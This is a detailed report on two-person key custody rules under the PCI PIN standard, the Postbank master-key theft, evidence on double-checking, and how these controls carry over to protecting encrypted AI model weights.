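The rules require a process that nobody can compromise "without collusion between at least two trusted individuals". Before they start, Alice and Bob must inspect the equipment for signs of tampering, such as a cable that neither of them recognises. The key-generating device then outputs two components, and each custodian may see only their own. An ordinary office computer may never hold a component in its memory. Between sessions, the device must be switched off or require a fresh login, so that a passer-by cannot generate keys.

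Alice and Bob must also remove any traces of the key that the process leaves behind. A printer ribbon can retain a readable copy of everything it printed, so they must destroy it immediately, along with any waste paper. If a separate device generated the key, they must erase it from that device as soon as they have transferred it. The assessor watches them do this and examines logs of past destruction.

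### The room where components are printed

Alice's component is now a string of characters that anyone with a phone could photograph. The company must print it inside a blind mailer, an envelope that hides its contents until it is torn open, or seal it in tamper-evident packaging immediately after printing. The company must use the printer for nothing else, keep it disconnected from any network and keep it under dual control.

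Requirement 6-3 also sets rules for the room:

- Its walls must be solid and run from floor to ceiling, and any windows must have locks, alarm sensors and a covering or position that stops people from looking in.
- Entry takes two authorised people, and an alarm must sound if one person stays in the room alone for more than 30 seconds.
- Cameras must record all activity, even in the dark, and cover the door, any safes and the equipment in use.
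- The company must keep the video for at least 45 days.
- The recording system must be in a separate secure place that nobody with access to the room can enter.

The 30-second limit enforces dual control between entries and exits. Without it, two people could enter together and one could then leave the other alone with the printer. The door system must also prevent "pass-back", in which someone who has entered hands their badge out for another person to use.

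These rules still allow someone with a borrowed badge to enter the room alone. If Bob lends his badge to Alice, she can present both at the door, and a system that counts badges will record two people inside and sound no alarm. The PCI Security Standards Council mentions biometrics as one option for the door, but a company can comply using only badges. The video would show that Alice was alone, but someone would have to watch it.

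The rule about the recording system matters because Alice could delete the evidence if she had access to the server. To test the rule, the assessor compares the list of people who may enter the room with the list of people who may access the recordings. No name should appear on both, so Alice would need a second accomplice, in a different job, to cover up what she had done.

A camera that films the printer might also film a key component. The company must therefore position its cameras so that nobody can read key material in the footage and the cameras don't record people typing passwords or opening combination locks. An assessor checks the positioning on site and looks at sample recordings.

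Companies must keep video for 45 days, but assessments are currently two years apart. Unless a company keeps recordings longer than required, an assessor can see video of only about 6 per cent of the period since the last assessment. If an investigator learns in June that someone may have copied a component in February, the recording has probably been deleted, and the company has to rely on written logs.

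### HSMs in someone else's building

A company that rents HSMs from a cloud provider cannot control the room that holds them, and the provider may not own the building. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PTS PIN Technical FAQs v3* (2021) allow a provider to keep its HSMs in another company's data centre on certain conditions. The data centre's staff must not have a login to the HSMs, as operators or administrators. The provider must install its own cameras and send the images to a server it controls at a different site.

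The HSM cabinets also need protection, and one accepted arrangement is for the provider's own staff to control access to them directly, under dual control. The same principle applies in the printing room, where people with access to the equipment cannot also have access to the recording. An AI company that rents space for its servers would face much the same problem.

An HSM's approval may also depend on where the customer installs it, according to a clarification listed among the changes in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Just Released Version 3.1 of the PCI PIN Security Standard*. Some PCI-approved HSMs are approved only for controlled or more secure environments, so if a buyer puts one in an ordinary office, the approval may not cover that installation.

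### Writing down what happened

Under requirement 7-2, the processor must log the generation of every higher-level key, including key-encryption keys that it exchanges with other organisations. The entry must have at least:

- the date and time;
- the name or identifier of the item;
- the purpose;
- the name and signature of each person involved;
- the numbers of the tamper-evident packages;
- the serial numbers of the devices.

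The package and serial numbers make the log harder to fake. Alice could invent an entry for a ceremony that never took place, but the package numbers would have to match bags in a safe, and the HSM's serial number a machine that was in the building that day. The signatures give each custodian a reason to care whether the entry is true.

The log must name the people who took part, but it does not have to record who else was in the room or anything that went wrong. A company should probably add these details, since an investigator may need them long after the video is gone.

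### Sending the components

Alice's component has to reach Carol, and Bob's has to reach Dan. Under requirement 8-1, the processor must send them through at least two separate communication channels, such as two courier firms. Sending them through the same firm on different days is not enough.

The PCI Security Standards Council does not explain this, but the reason is probably that a dishonest driver who regularly collects from the processor could open both Monday's parcel and Thursday's. The delay would only make him wait three days for the key. If two courier firms carried the parcels, he would need an accomplice at the other firm.

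Each component travels in a numbered bag that shows damage if someone opens it. The processor must send the bag's serial number separately from the bag, and the bank must check the number before using the component. Otherwise, a thief could open the bag, copy the component and seal it in a new bag of the same type, and Carol would have no reason to suspect anything. If she knows from the separate message that the number should be 1041, the thief also has to forge a bag with that number. The numbered bags that couriers supply do not meet the requirement.

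Staff may not email a key component, even encrypted, unless a secure cryptographic device encrypted it first. Otherwise, the component would sit unprotected in a computer's memory just before encryption, and support staff can often recover the contents of encrypted corporate email. The standard also bans dictating components, faxing them or leaving them on voicemail.

Another option is to load the key into an HSM and ship the device. It must take two people to start the HSM, and the processor must send whatever enables it, such as two smart cards, by a different route. The assessor checks the transport records to confirm that no one person could have obtained both the device and the cards.

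For components sent in bags, the assessor reads the shipping procedure, talks to staff and checks records of past transfers. The records should show which channel carried each component, how the serial number was sent and whether the bank confirmed it before opening the bag. Both companies are responsible for protecting the components in transit.

### When a bag arrives damaged

Suppose Carol's bag arrives with a torn seal. The bank must assess what happened and document the analysis. If it confirms a compromise that could have let one person learn the key, the companies must destroy and replace the components and every key encrypted under that key.

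That condition covers fewer cases than it first appears to. A thief who copies only Carol's component learns nothing about the key, so the bank might reasonably conclude that nobody knows it and keep using the key. But the thief now needs only Dan's component. If the thief is Dan, he already has the key. If not, he could approach Dan, who could now betray the bank without Carol's help.

In this example, the key isn't in use yet, so replacing it requires little more than two new courier deliveries. I would replace it after any confirmed theft of a component. The decision is harder when the key already protects thousands of others, and the condition gives companies some discretion there.

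### Loading the key

Carol and Dan check the bag numbers and inspect the HSM and its cables before they open the envelopes. Each then enters a component privately, using a secure cryptographic device. The standard bans entering components on a keyboard attached to an HSM, because someone could record the keystrokes. As with generation, no camera may be able to see the characters.

Some companies load keys from a portable device instead, and no one person may be able to use that device alone. The bank could meet this rule with two smart cards, physical locks, or two passwords of at least five characters each. If the device accepts only one password, the bank may split it into halves of at least five characters and give one half to each custodian.

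The rule against cutting a key in half doesn't extend to passwords because an attacker can't test password guesses as quickly. Someone with half of a key can try the missing half on fast computers of their own, but password guesses have to be typed into the device. If the missing half of the password is five digits, there are 100,000 possibilities. At one guess every ten seconds, Dan would need nearly twelve days alone with the device to try them all. Five digits is still short for protecting something so valuable, and with letters and symbols, trying every possibility would take far longer.

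The custodians also need to check, without seeing the key, that the HSM has built it correctly. The HSM therefore calculates a check value. For keys used with AES, a standard modern cipher, it uses the new key to compute an authentication code for a block of zeros and shows at most the first ten hexadecimal digits. Carol and Dan compare these digits with the check value from the processor. If Dan has mistyped a character, the chance that all ten digits still match is about one in a trillion.

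The assessor attends a loading or a demonstration and checks that each designated custodian enters their own component and that each component is as long as the finished key. Records of earlier loadings must show that two authorised people were present. The bank's log of each loading must include the date, the time, the people involved and the number of devices loaded.

### Storing what is left

Carol and Dan may want to keep their components in case the HSM fails. Each component goes into a fresh numbered bag and then into secure storage that only its authorised custodians can open. If a component is on a smart card or other electronic medium, the bank must erase the medium unless it might have to load the component again. If the bank keeps the medium, it must store it under dual control.

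I think the standard's best test is the one for stored components. The assessor compares the number on each bag with the last entry in the access log, then traces the key's movements in and out of storage since at least the previous audit. Suppose the log shows that Carol opened bag 1041 in March to reload the HSM and resealed her component in bag 1087. If the safe now contains bag 1090, somebody has opened 1087 without recording it.

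The test does not depend on anyone's memory or honesty in an interview, but it detects the intrusion late. If assessments happen every two years, a thief could have had the component for most of that time, unless the bank checks its own bags more often.

Assessors can apply the same idea to the physical tokens that enable key loading, such as brass keys and chip cards. These also go into numbered packaging, and assessors check the contents of the safe against the log.

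### Choosing custodians

Two people protect a key poorly if both will do whatever the same boss asks, so the PIN standard has rules on who may be a custodian. Each key component must have one or more named custodians, and the company should appoint as few as practical, typically one and a backup. Custodians sign a form accepting their responsibilities, and a manager signs to authorise them.

Backup custodians are necessary because people fall ill, but each one adds to the number of pairs who could collude to rebuild the key. With one custodian for each of two components, only one pair can do so, but with three for each, nine pairs can. The standard permits a whole team to share one component's password, as long as nobody on the team can also get the other component.

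Custodians who together could form the key must not all report directly to the same manager, who might otherwise order or pressure them to hand over their components. The assessor checks this by comparing the list of custodians with the organisation chart. A small company that cannot arrange its reporting lines this way may use other safeguards, including training custodians not to give components to their manager.

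Two custodians in different departments may have ties that an organisation chart does not show. They may be married, or may both owe their jobs to the same founder. The rule also covers only direct reports, so two managers who each supervise one custodian could themselves report to the same executive. It still removes the easiest route to collusion, in which one middle manager orders two subordinates to cooperate.

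When a custodian leaves, the company must change any passwords that person used to enforce dual control.

### Destroying the key

When the key reaches the end of its life, the companies have to destroy it everywhere, including the components in both safes. Erasing it from the HSM is not enough if someone could still rebuild it from the components in Carol's and Dan's bags.

A witness who is not a custodian of any part of the key must watch the destruction and sign a statement. An outsider makes sense because Carol and Dan could gain the most by pretending to destroy the components. The assessor observes how staff destroy key material and examines the records of past destructions, including the witnesses' signatures.

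A signature cannot prove that no copy exists. Carol might have memorised her component or photographed it years earlier, and the witness could not know. The companies can be much more confident about a key that HSMs generated and exchanged without showing a component to anyone, so it is often safest not to print components at all.

### Who enforces the rules

The Council writes the standard but leaves enforcement to the card brands, which decide who must comply and from what date. The Council also trains and qualifies the assessors who visit companies.

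After the visit, the assessor writes a report on compliance. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI PIN v3.0 ROC Reporting Template* describes this report as a summary of the assessor's working papers, which contain interview notes, screenshots, configuration data and other evidence. A bank that receives a processor's report therefore relies on the assessor's judgement of evidence the bank may never see.

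An assessor who wants to be hired again may be reluctant to fail a client. Visa tried to reduce this risk by telling companies to change both the assessment firm and the individual assessors after two consecutive review cycles at a site, unless Visa approved otherwise. With two years between reviews, that would mean a change about every four years.

Visa closed its PIN programme on 1 October 2023. According to usd's *Important Update to the PCI PIN Program* (2025), the Council published its own list of service providers that comply with the standard on 19 May 2025. For more than a year and a half between those dates, customers had no central list from either body where they could look up a processor.

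The brands, not the PIN standard, set any fines or other penalties for failing an assessment, and these may differ between brands. A provider that fails would presumably have to fix the problem before it could join or stay on the Council's list, and customers who check the list might go elsewhere in the meantime.

Failing a test also does not mean that a key has been stolen. If an assessor finds that the component printer is connected to the office network, the processor has broken a rule and must disconnect the printer, but it may not have to replace any keys. It must replace them only if it confirms that one person could have learned them. With a networked printer and 45 days of video, the processor may find that hard to confirm or rule out.

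### The new standard for key management operations

The PCI Security Standards Council has been working on a successor to these rules, called Key Management Operations (KMO). *How the PCI SSC Standards Work Together* (2024), published by the Council, listed KMO among the standards planned for 2025 and 2026. KMO is meant to be a single set of rules for handling keys that other payment standards refer to.

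At first, KMO will cover the same material as the PIN standard and the key management part of the Council's standard for point-to-point encryption (P2PE), which protects card data between the shop terminal and the processor. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI P2PE v3.1 Standard* (2021) updated the P2PE standard to align it with version 3.1 of the PIN rules. A company that handles both PINs and card data now has to show assessors similar controls under two programmes.

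The PCI Security Standards Council asked for comments on KMO twice, from 16 June to 18 July 2025 and from 24 November 2025 to 9 January 2026. Participants had to accept a non-disclosure agreement before downloading either draft. In the second round, each company could submit up to 50 comments, and the Council's questions included whether assessors could adequately verify the requirements and whether any were too onerous.

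The instructions for that second round, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Read Me First* (2025), set out how the Council then expected the assessment programme to work:

| | PIN programme | KMO programme, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Full reassessment | Every two years | Every three years |
| Annual check | None | Yes |
| Keys covered | PIN keys | PIN keys and keys for other card data, with more to follow |
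| HSM rental services | No separate category | A category of their own |

With the longer interval, a broken control could go unnoticed by an outside assessor for an extra year. The annual check is meant to make up for this. The PCI Security Standards Council describes it in one place as a "checkpoint-style assessment" and in another as self-validation, which suggests that the company would do much of the checking itself. If so, the check would be useful for catching neglect but less useful for catching an insider who can influence the answers.

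The HSM rental category, which covers providers that manage HSMs for several customers, is probably the most relevant to companies outside the payment industry. An AI company that rents HSMs from a listed provider would get some evidence about who can enter the room and open the cabinets, although the assessment would concern payment keys and not the AI company's own.

Version 1.0 was published in September 2026. As of 9 October, according to usd, assessors still had no standard templates for reporting their findings. It is unclear whether the final text is publicly available or how it words the rules on dual control. usd mentions clear roles, separation of duties and defined tests, and expects closer attention to how companies replace and destroy keys, but quotes no clause on dual control.

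The PIN rules are still in force, but in late 2025 the Council planned to replace them eventually with KMO's requirements. The PIN programme would continue but would refer assessors to the KMO text.

Before that happens, the Council plans a period, probably of at least a year, in which both sets of rules are valid. If that period starts in September 2026, the PIN requirements should remain in force until at least September 2027, and longer if it starts only when the assessment programme is ready. As with ISO/IEC 19790, anyone who uses a payment clause for another purpose should therefore cite the edition.

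## What is known about whether two-person controls work

No published study measures how much dual control reduces key theft. The case for it rests mainly on arithmetic, supported by a few incidents and by research on two-person checks in other settings, especially hospitals. The calculated benefit is large if the two people fail independently, but there are good reasons to expect them to fail together.

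### When two people fail together

Suppose an approver wrongly agrees to 1 per cent of dangerous requests, such as requests to export a key to an outsider. If a second approver is equally careful and the two make mistakes independently, both will agree to a dangerous request with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Out of 10,000 dangerous requests, one would get through on average, compared with 100 under a single approver.

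If half of each approver's failures have a cause that affects both approvers, such as a forged email that both believe, this cause alone makes both fail with probability 0.005. Separate mistakes that coincide add 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.000025. The total is about 0.005, so the second approver only halves the risk from 0.01.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both approve | Dangerous requests approved, out of 10,000 |
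|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 50% | 0.0050 | 50 |
| All | 0.0100 | 100 |

A third approver hardly helps if the common cause affects that person too. In the 50 per cent case, adding one leaves the risk at about 0.005, whereas reducing the common share to 10 per cent would cut it to 0.0011. A company with two approvers may therefore gain more from making them independent than from adding a third.

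Deference is a common cause of failure in two-person controls. If a senior engineer approves a request first, a junior colleague may assume that the engineer has checked it and sign without reading. Hiding the first decision until both people have decided would make this less likely. Routine has a similar effect, because someone who has approved 2,000 requests without seeing a bad one has little reason to study the next. Two custodians with the same manager may also both give in to the same order, and the payment rules on reporting lines are meant to prevent this.

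Two-person controls can also fail because of flaws in the equipment. Early academic work found that the interfaces of some bank hardware security modules (HSMs) let one insider defeat split knowledge, and manufacturers changed those interfaces.

### The stolen master key at Postbank

South Africa's Postbank, then a division of the Post Office, took over paying most social grants in 2018. It issued bank cards to millions of recipients, and a master key protected the cards and their PINs.

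The bank moved its data centre in July 2018. According to the Sunday Times' *Postbank forced to replace 12-million bank cards after employees steal 'master key'* (2020), the breach happened because someone printed the key unencrypted at the old data centre in Pretoria. GroundUp's *Postbank security breach highlights SASSA's failures* dates the printing to the move, but Winant's *South Africa's PostBank is Replacing 12 Million Bank Cards* (2020) dates it to December. Winant also summarises a forensic report from July 2019, which found that the key had been in clear text on at least one laptop and was still compromised.

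The first official sign of trouble was serious irregularities on the cards in February 2019, according to the South African Reserve Bank's *Variation Notice* (2021). That September the Reserve Bank gave Postbank 18 months to replace about 12 million cards. The Sunday Times put the cost at R1 billion, or about $58 million.

Press reports put the losses at about R56 million, or a little over $3 million, in 25,000 fraudulent transactions. The stolen key may not have caused all of them. GroundUp dates the fraud from March 2018 to December 2019, so some of it would have happened before the data centre moved. FinTech Futures' *Postbank replaces 12m cards after employees steal master key* dates it from March to December 2019, which fits the timing of the theft better.

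In a December 2020 reply to a parliamentary question, Lindiwe Zulu, the minister of social development, confirmed that someone had compromised the master keys but said that no recipient had lost grant money as a result. BusinessTech's *Government to replace Sassa grant cards after security breach* (2021) reported the reply, and People's Assembly reproduces it. She blamed the fraud on poor control of the cards within the post office. The R56 million is therefore better treated as a reported total for fraud in the period than as the loss caused by the stolen key. Even if the key caused all of it, replacing the cards was expected to cost about eighteen times as much.

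Postbank missed the South African Reserve Bank's original deadline of 31 March 2021. The regulator imposed new conditions that December and later extended them three times. Its *Variation Notice* (2023) moved the deadline to 31 March 2025 and ruled out further extensions. Five days before that date, Postbank reported that about a million old cards were still in use. The regulator granted another 15 months that August. *New deadline for phase-out of SASSA Gold Cards* (Damons, 2025) reports that Tim Masela, who heads the regulator's payment system department, told Parliament that extensions were the least disruptive option. Withdrawing Postbank's permission to operate would have cut people off from their money.

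The number of cards to replace had fallen well below 12 million by then. GroundUp's *Postbank has yet to apply for a banking licence* reports 2.6 million clients in March 2025, about half of whom had switched. By 28 August 2026, seven and a half years after the irregularities came to light, 1.8 million grant recipients had new cards, over 80 per cent of Postbank's target, according to Bizcommunity's *Black is the new gold*.

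### Which controls were missing

Split knowledge was clearly one of the controls that failed at Postbank, although no official public account lists them. The whole key was readable on a laptop and on paper, which the payment industry's PIN standard forbids.

It is harder to tell whether Postbank had dual control. Press reports blame "employees" in the plural, so two people may have been present when the key was printed and may have stolen it together. If one employee could print it alone, Postbank had no effective dual control.

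The Reserve Bank's orders suggest what else was lacking. In 2021 it told Postbank to hire enough payment experts, comply with PCI DSS and secure its whole key management environment as the regulator or the payments association had already prescribed. The South African Reserve Bank's *Variation Notice* (2025) went further and required an independent auditor to witness every key ceremony, the formal procedure for generating or loading a key. The auditor must report to the Reserve Bank in writing every two weeks, and the regulator can send its own observer.

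These outside witnesses address the risk that both people will fail for the same reason. Two Postbank employees might share a manager or reasons to hide a mistake, but an auditor approved by the Reserve Bank is less likely to share these with an employee.

The regulator also ordered Postbank to generate a new key in a secure environment and issue a second version of the replacement card. Postbank had suspended the first version in April 2025 to "embed additional controls", the Reserve Bank told GroundUp. This suggests that the regulator also had doubts about how Postbank had handled the replacement key, although nobody has publicly reported that the key was stolen.

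Postbank's experience shows how expensive it can be to leave a whole key readable, but not how often split knowledge prevents such a theft. Newspapers don't report on banks that keep whole keys on laptops without a theft, or on custodians who collude without getting caught.

### A larger theft by another route

Postbank lost more money in less than two weeks in October 2021. Daily Maverick's *The great Sassa swindle* (2022) reports that thieves took about R89.5 million by crediting large sums to 279 grant recipients' accounts and withdrawing the money at cash machines. Consultants hired to investigate thought an insider was the more plausible culprit but could not be sure, partly because log files were missing. On the day the bank discovered the scheme, somebody created privileged user accounts and began erasing the audit trail with them. Postbank found and disabled the privileged accounts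 a week later.

Two-person approval for large credits might have stopped someone from changing a balance in the database, and two-person approval for deleting logs would have made the investigation easier. Requiring two people to handle the master key would not have prevented the balance change.

Collusion is another difficulty. According to the Parliament of South Africa, the auditing firm KPMG found that criminal syndicates had worked with a supplier and Postbank employees in frauds that cost R92 million. This total may include the October theft. A syndicate that has recruited one employee can try to recruit the second approver. In September 2025, Masela said that fraud linked to the stolen key was under control but that rogue employees could still cause incidents (Daniels, 2025, *Over 400 000 gold Sassa cards still not migrated*).

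### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have produced some of the few measurements of how well two-person checks work. Many require a second nurse to verify the patient, drug and dose before anyone gives a high-risk medicine.

*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison in which nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines when one person checked and 2.12 when two did. The researchers doubted that a difference this small, a 29 per cent reduction, mattered clinically. If the second nurse had independently caught 99 per cent of the errors, the rate would have fallen to about 0.03. A second nurse may be unable to catch some errors, but the gap between 2.12 and 0.03 is still very large.

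*Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital in Victoria, Australia, that tried dropping the second check. For seven months, a single registered nurse checked medicines that had previously needed two people, including insulin, chemotherapy drugs and drugs of addiction. Staff reported four administration errors in that period and five in the same months of the previous year. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few errors the study could easily have missed a real effect. It also relied on incident reports, which leave out errors that nobody noticed or reported.

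*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a more favourable result. Staff double-checked 260 prescriptions, of which 11 had missed doses, and the study reported a 30 per cent reduction in risk. Part of that reduction may be due to differences between the patients or the shifts, unless staff chose at random which prescriptions to double-check.

Koyama and colleagues found in a systematic review that there was insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a 2025 review, restates their finding more strongly, saying that double-checking as nurses carry it out is not effective. Koyama's more cautious conclusion seems better supported, because most of the comparative studies did not define an independent check or measure how often nurses made one. *Tackling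 medication errors* also calls the overall effect uncertain, but cites one study that linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors.

Part of the difficulty is that "double-checking" covers different kinds of behaviour. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose alone and then compares answers. In a primed check, the first nurse says, for example, "that's five millilitres, isn't it?" and the colleague agrees. Both produce the same two signatures, and *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, points out that a completed form doesn't prove that anyone checked independently. The review also lists reasons nurses skip the check, including interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded wards, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low.

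### From mistakes to theft

The hospital studies measure mistakes, and theft differs from mistakes in ways that could make a second person either more or less effective. Unlike a nurse who has misread a label, a thief wants the second person to notice nothing, and may forge documents or make the request on a busy afternoon. A second person who misses mistakes will probably miss some well-disguised thefts too.

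On the other hand, a busy nurse can skip a check, but an HSM with a properly configured quorum won't act until enough people have approved, though they may still approve without paying attention. Requiring a second person can also deter theft, which it can't do for honest mistakes. The effect on key theft could therefore be much larger or smaller than 29 per cent.

The finding about independence applies to key management better than any of the numbers do. An approver who sees only what the requester typed is primed by it. If the approver looks up the request in a separate system, or calls the person who supposedly needs the key, the second approval adds new information.

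How often people must approve requests probably matters too. Staff load a master key only a few times in its life, so they can give each occasion close attention. If an AI company required two people to approve every decryption of its weights, they might face dozens of requests a day, and approving them would become routine, like checking drugs on a medicine round. The company would probably do better to reserve human approval for rare operations, such as exporting a copy, and have software enforce fixed limits on the rest.

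Laboratory experiments on bribery come closer to theft, because the participants decide whether to do something dishonest. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied a two-person rule to the side offering the bribe. The rule had no effect when participants played once, but it reduced bribes when the game was repeated. The repeated version is closer to key custody, since custodians may work together for years, but that also gives a dishonest custodian time to find out which colleague might help. Laboratory games also involve small sums and no risk of prison, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a company.

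### Can more safeguards make a system less safe?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could produce less security. He gave three reasons:

- **Common-mode error.** The safeguards may fail together, and an added guard may be the very insider that the others are there to stop.
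- **Social shirking.** Each guard may do less in the belief that someone else will do the work.
- **Overcompensation.** An organisation that feels safer may take more risks.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tested Sagan's three ideas by simulating a simple security system as more guards joined it. The results supported two of them, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that Sagan's conclusions follow from plausible assumptions, but not how often these problems occur in real organisations.

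For keys, the first problem depends on whether a company increases the number of people who may approve use of the key or the number who must. Suppose again that each custodian independently has a 1 per cent chance of turning malicious in a given year. In a 2-of-3 scheme, the chance that at least two are malicious, enough to use the key, is about 0.03 per cent. If the company appoints seven more custodians but still requires only two, the chance rises to about 0.43 per cent, fourteen times as high. Requiring three of the ten lowers it to about 0.01 per cent. Adding custodians made the key less safe, as Sagan would predict, but raising the quorum more than offset the added risk. If the custodians are not independent, the higher quorum helps less.

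Raising the quorum does nothing to reduce shirking and may increase it, because each of five approvers can more easily assume that another has read the request. Double-checking by nurses can likewise spread responsibility until nobody feels much of it. A company confident in its five-person quorum might also overcompensate by spending less on vetting staff or letting too many systems depend on the same key.

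Large quorums also tempt people to work around them. Hospitals skip checks when no second nurse is free, and a company that can never get five custodians together may start keeping all their smart cards in one drawer.

### Deterrence and records

The main reply to Sagan is that dual control can prevent a theft even if the second person is bad at spotting one. An extra guard may have access that he can abuse alone, but a custodian under dual control needs an accomplice, and trying to recruit one risks exposure. If one colleague in three would report an improper approach, a thief who needs one accomplice has a one-in-three chance of being exposed before stealing anything, and a thief who needs two has a five-in-nine chance. A thief who knows the colleagues well would choose more carefully, so the real risk may be lower.

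Dual control also creates a record of who took part, if the system or the staff log each approval. An approver whose name is on that record may be less likely to shirk, and a thief has to worry about what the other person will tell an investigator.

Deterrence works on employees who expect to be caught, but not on an outsider in another country who has stolen two employees' credentials. Records help only if the thieves can't delete them, and at Postbank somebody spent a week deleting records. A company should therefore keep them where no approver and no single administrator can alter them.

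Sagan's argument is strongest against adding people without considering what they have in common or what each can do alone. It is weaker against the basic two-person rule, because requiring two people instead of one prevents anyone from acting alone. A second approver may therefore be worth having even if their checking adds little.

### Why nobody has measured the effect

Key theft is rare, and victims have good reasons to keep it quiet. Suppose that, without dual control, one company in 1,000 loses a key to an insider each year, and that dual control halves the rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 47,000 company-years of data from companies with dual control, as many from companies without it, and honest reporting of thefts by both groups.

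Even then, the comparison might be misleading. Companies that adopt dual control probably also vet their staff better and buy better hardware, so they might lose fewer keys for reasons unrelated to the second person. Randomly assigning companies to go without dual control would solve this problem, but few would agree to take part.

A company can test its own approvers by sending them realistic but improper requests in a system where approval does no harm. Suppose it sends 200 such requests to two approvers and each wrongly approves 20. If their mistakes were independent, they would both approve about two of the same requests on average. If they both approve the same twelve, most of their failures probably have a common cause, and the company should look for it before adding a third approver.

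## Which key rules carry over to encrypted model weights

The rules on split knowledge and dual control apply almost unchanged to the key that encrypts a model's weights, since it is a key like any other. They fit the weights themselves much less well, because many machines must hold the weights in readable form whenever the model is running. No key management standard explains how its clauses apply to model weights, so the mapping here is this report's own analysis. The closest published source is a set of five security levels for model weights from the US research organisation RAND (2024), which includes several rules that require more than one person but does not derive them from the key standards.

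### A 2-terabyte file and a 32-byte key

A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, fills a 2-terabyte file. An AI company could divide the file into 100 pieces of 20 gigabytes, encrypt each with its own data-encryption key, and use an HSM to hold the 32-byte key-encryption key that wraps those 100 keys. The file is 62.5 billion times as large as the key-encryption key.

The encrypted weights and their key need different protection because they differ so much in size. Sending a 2-terabyte weight file over a one-gigabit connection takes more than four hours, which gives the company some chance to notice. The key can be written as 64 characters on a sticky note. Limiting network traffic can therefore slow the theft of the file but not of the key, and a thief who already has the encrypted file needs only the key.

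Custody rules matter at five points in the key's life.

**Creating the key.** The HSM generates the key internally while two people watch. Nobody sees the key, so there is nothing to split yet. The weights are a bigger worry because they exist before anyone encrypts them. Training regularly saves copies of the weights, and one unencrypted copy on a researcher's disk would make the precautions around the key pointless. From its third security level up, RAND allows weights only in a few centrally managed places, where employees cannot simply make another copy.

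To back up the key, the company splits it into five shares, gives each to a different custodian and requires three to rebuild it. At its highest security level, RAND would rule out any system for retrieving a lost key, even if the data are then lost forever, and this arguably includes a set of shares. NIST treats key recovery as a normal part of key management, and Barker and Barker's draft has an appendix on it, with a section on keys for stored data. A company could avoid key recovery and still guard against losing the model by keeping the weights at two sites under unrelated keys. If it lost one key, it would still have the copy at the other site.

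**Authorising a new place to decrypt.** When the company opens a data centre, its servers need the data-encryption keys. Two people should approve the new site before the HSM gives its servers the keys. This decision is probably the most important of the five, because the servers can then fetch the keys at every restart without further approval.

**Exporting a copy.** Moving the encrypted file does little harm unless the recipient can also get the key. The company should still record where each encrypted copy goes, because a later leak of the key would expose all of them. The two-person rule should apply to releasing a key and to any readable copy. RAND proposes that several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, approve each full copy, and that no more than 20 people be allowed to make copies.

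Once the company has destroyed the key in its HSMs and enough of its shares that the rest cannot reconstruct it, nobody can start the model from the encrypted file. Servers that already hold the data-encryption keys in memory can keep running the model until someone shuts them down, and any unencrypted copy elsewhere remains usable.

### The rules, clause by clause

| Original rule | Purpose | Version for weights | Does it hold? |
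|---|---|---|---|
| A plaintext key may exist only inside a protected device (PIN standard) | Nobody can read or copy the key | Readable weights may exist only in protected memory, under approved software | Fully for the key; only partly for the weights |
| Any k − 1 shares reveal nothing about the key except possibly its length (NIST) | A custodian gains nothing from one share | Split the key-encryption key this way, not the file | Yes |
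| A plaintext key leaves a module only in parts, with a separate login for each (FIPS 140-3, Level 3) | One person cannot take the key | Two people approve each new place to decrypt and each readable copy | Yes for open requests; no for secret copying from memory |
| Staff sign a log when they generate a higher-level key (PIN standard) | Investigators can find out who took part | Staff sign for new keys, new sites and exports; software logs routine decryption | Yes, for rare events |
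| Nobody may have access to enough shares to form the key (PIN standard) | One person cannot collect the parts over time | One share per person, and no administrator with control over enough shares or approver accounts | Yes, if the company also checks administrators |
| Replace a key that one person may have learned (PIN standard) | The stolen key becomes useless | Re-encrypt the company's copies under a new key | No, if the thief already has the encrypted file |

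Splitting the 32-byte key avoids the problems of splitting the weights themselves. XOR and secret sharing both work on files of any size, but five shares of this file would take up 10 terabytes, and the company would have to rebuild the file to run the model. Cutting the file into sections would be worse, because each section could be valuable to its holder. RAND warns that a quarter of a model's weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

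Key ceremonies are practical only for rare events. Suppose the company runs 500 copies of the model and restarts each once a week. Each copy needs all 100 data-encryption keys, so the HSM unwraps keys 50,000 times a week. Software has to record each unwrapping, and people sign only for decisions such as adding a data centre.

The rule on replacing keys doesn't carry over to model weights, because an AI company can re-encrypt its own copies but can't change a copy that a thief has already decrypted. When thieves copied Postbank's master key, the bank could issue new cards under a new key, though this was slow and costly. An AI company could train a better model, but the stolen one would still work. Rules for weights therefore have to prevent more thefts, since the company can do so little afterwards.

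### Weights in use

A payment HSM can do its whole job without releasing the PIN key, because both the key and the job are small. The device receives an encrypted PIN, decrypts it, re-encrypts it for the next bank and sends it on.

An HSM can't run a trillion-parameter model this way. Running the model means repeatedly multiplying by its weights on specialised chips called accelerators, mostly GPUs. If each accelerator had room for 200 gigabytes of weights, one copy of the model would need at least ten. At ten per copy, the company's 500 copies would need 5,000 accelerators, each holding a tenth of the weights in readable form while in service.

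Someone who can read that memory doesn't need the key. Even if every custodian has followed the rules, an engineer who debugs the serving software may be able to save the weights to a disk with an ordinary command, and the HSM would register nothing unusual. Key custody protects the weights in storage and controls where they can be decrypted, but not what happens to them in memory afterwards.

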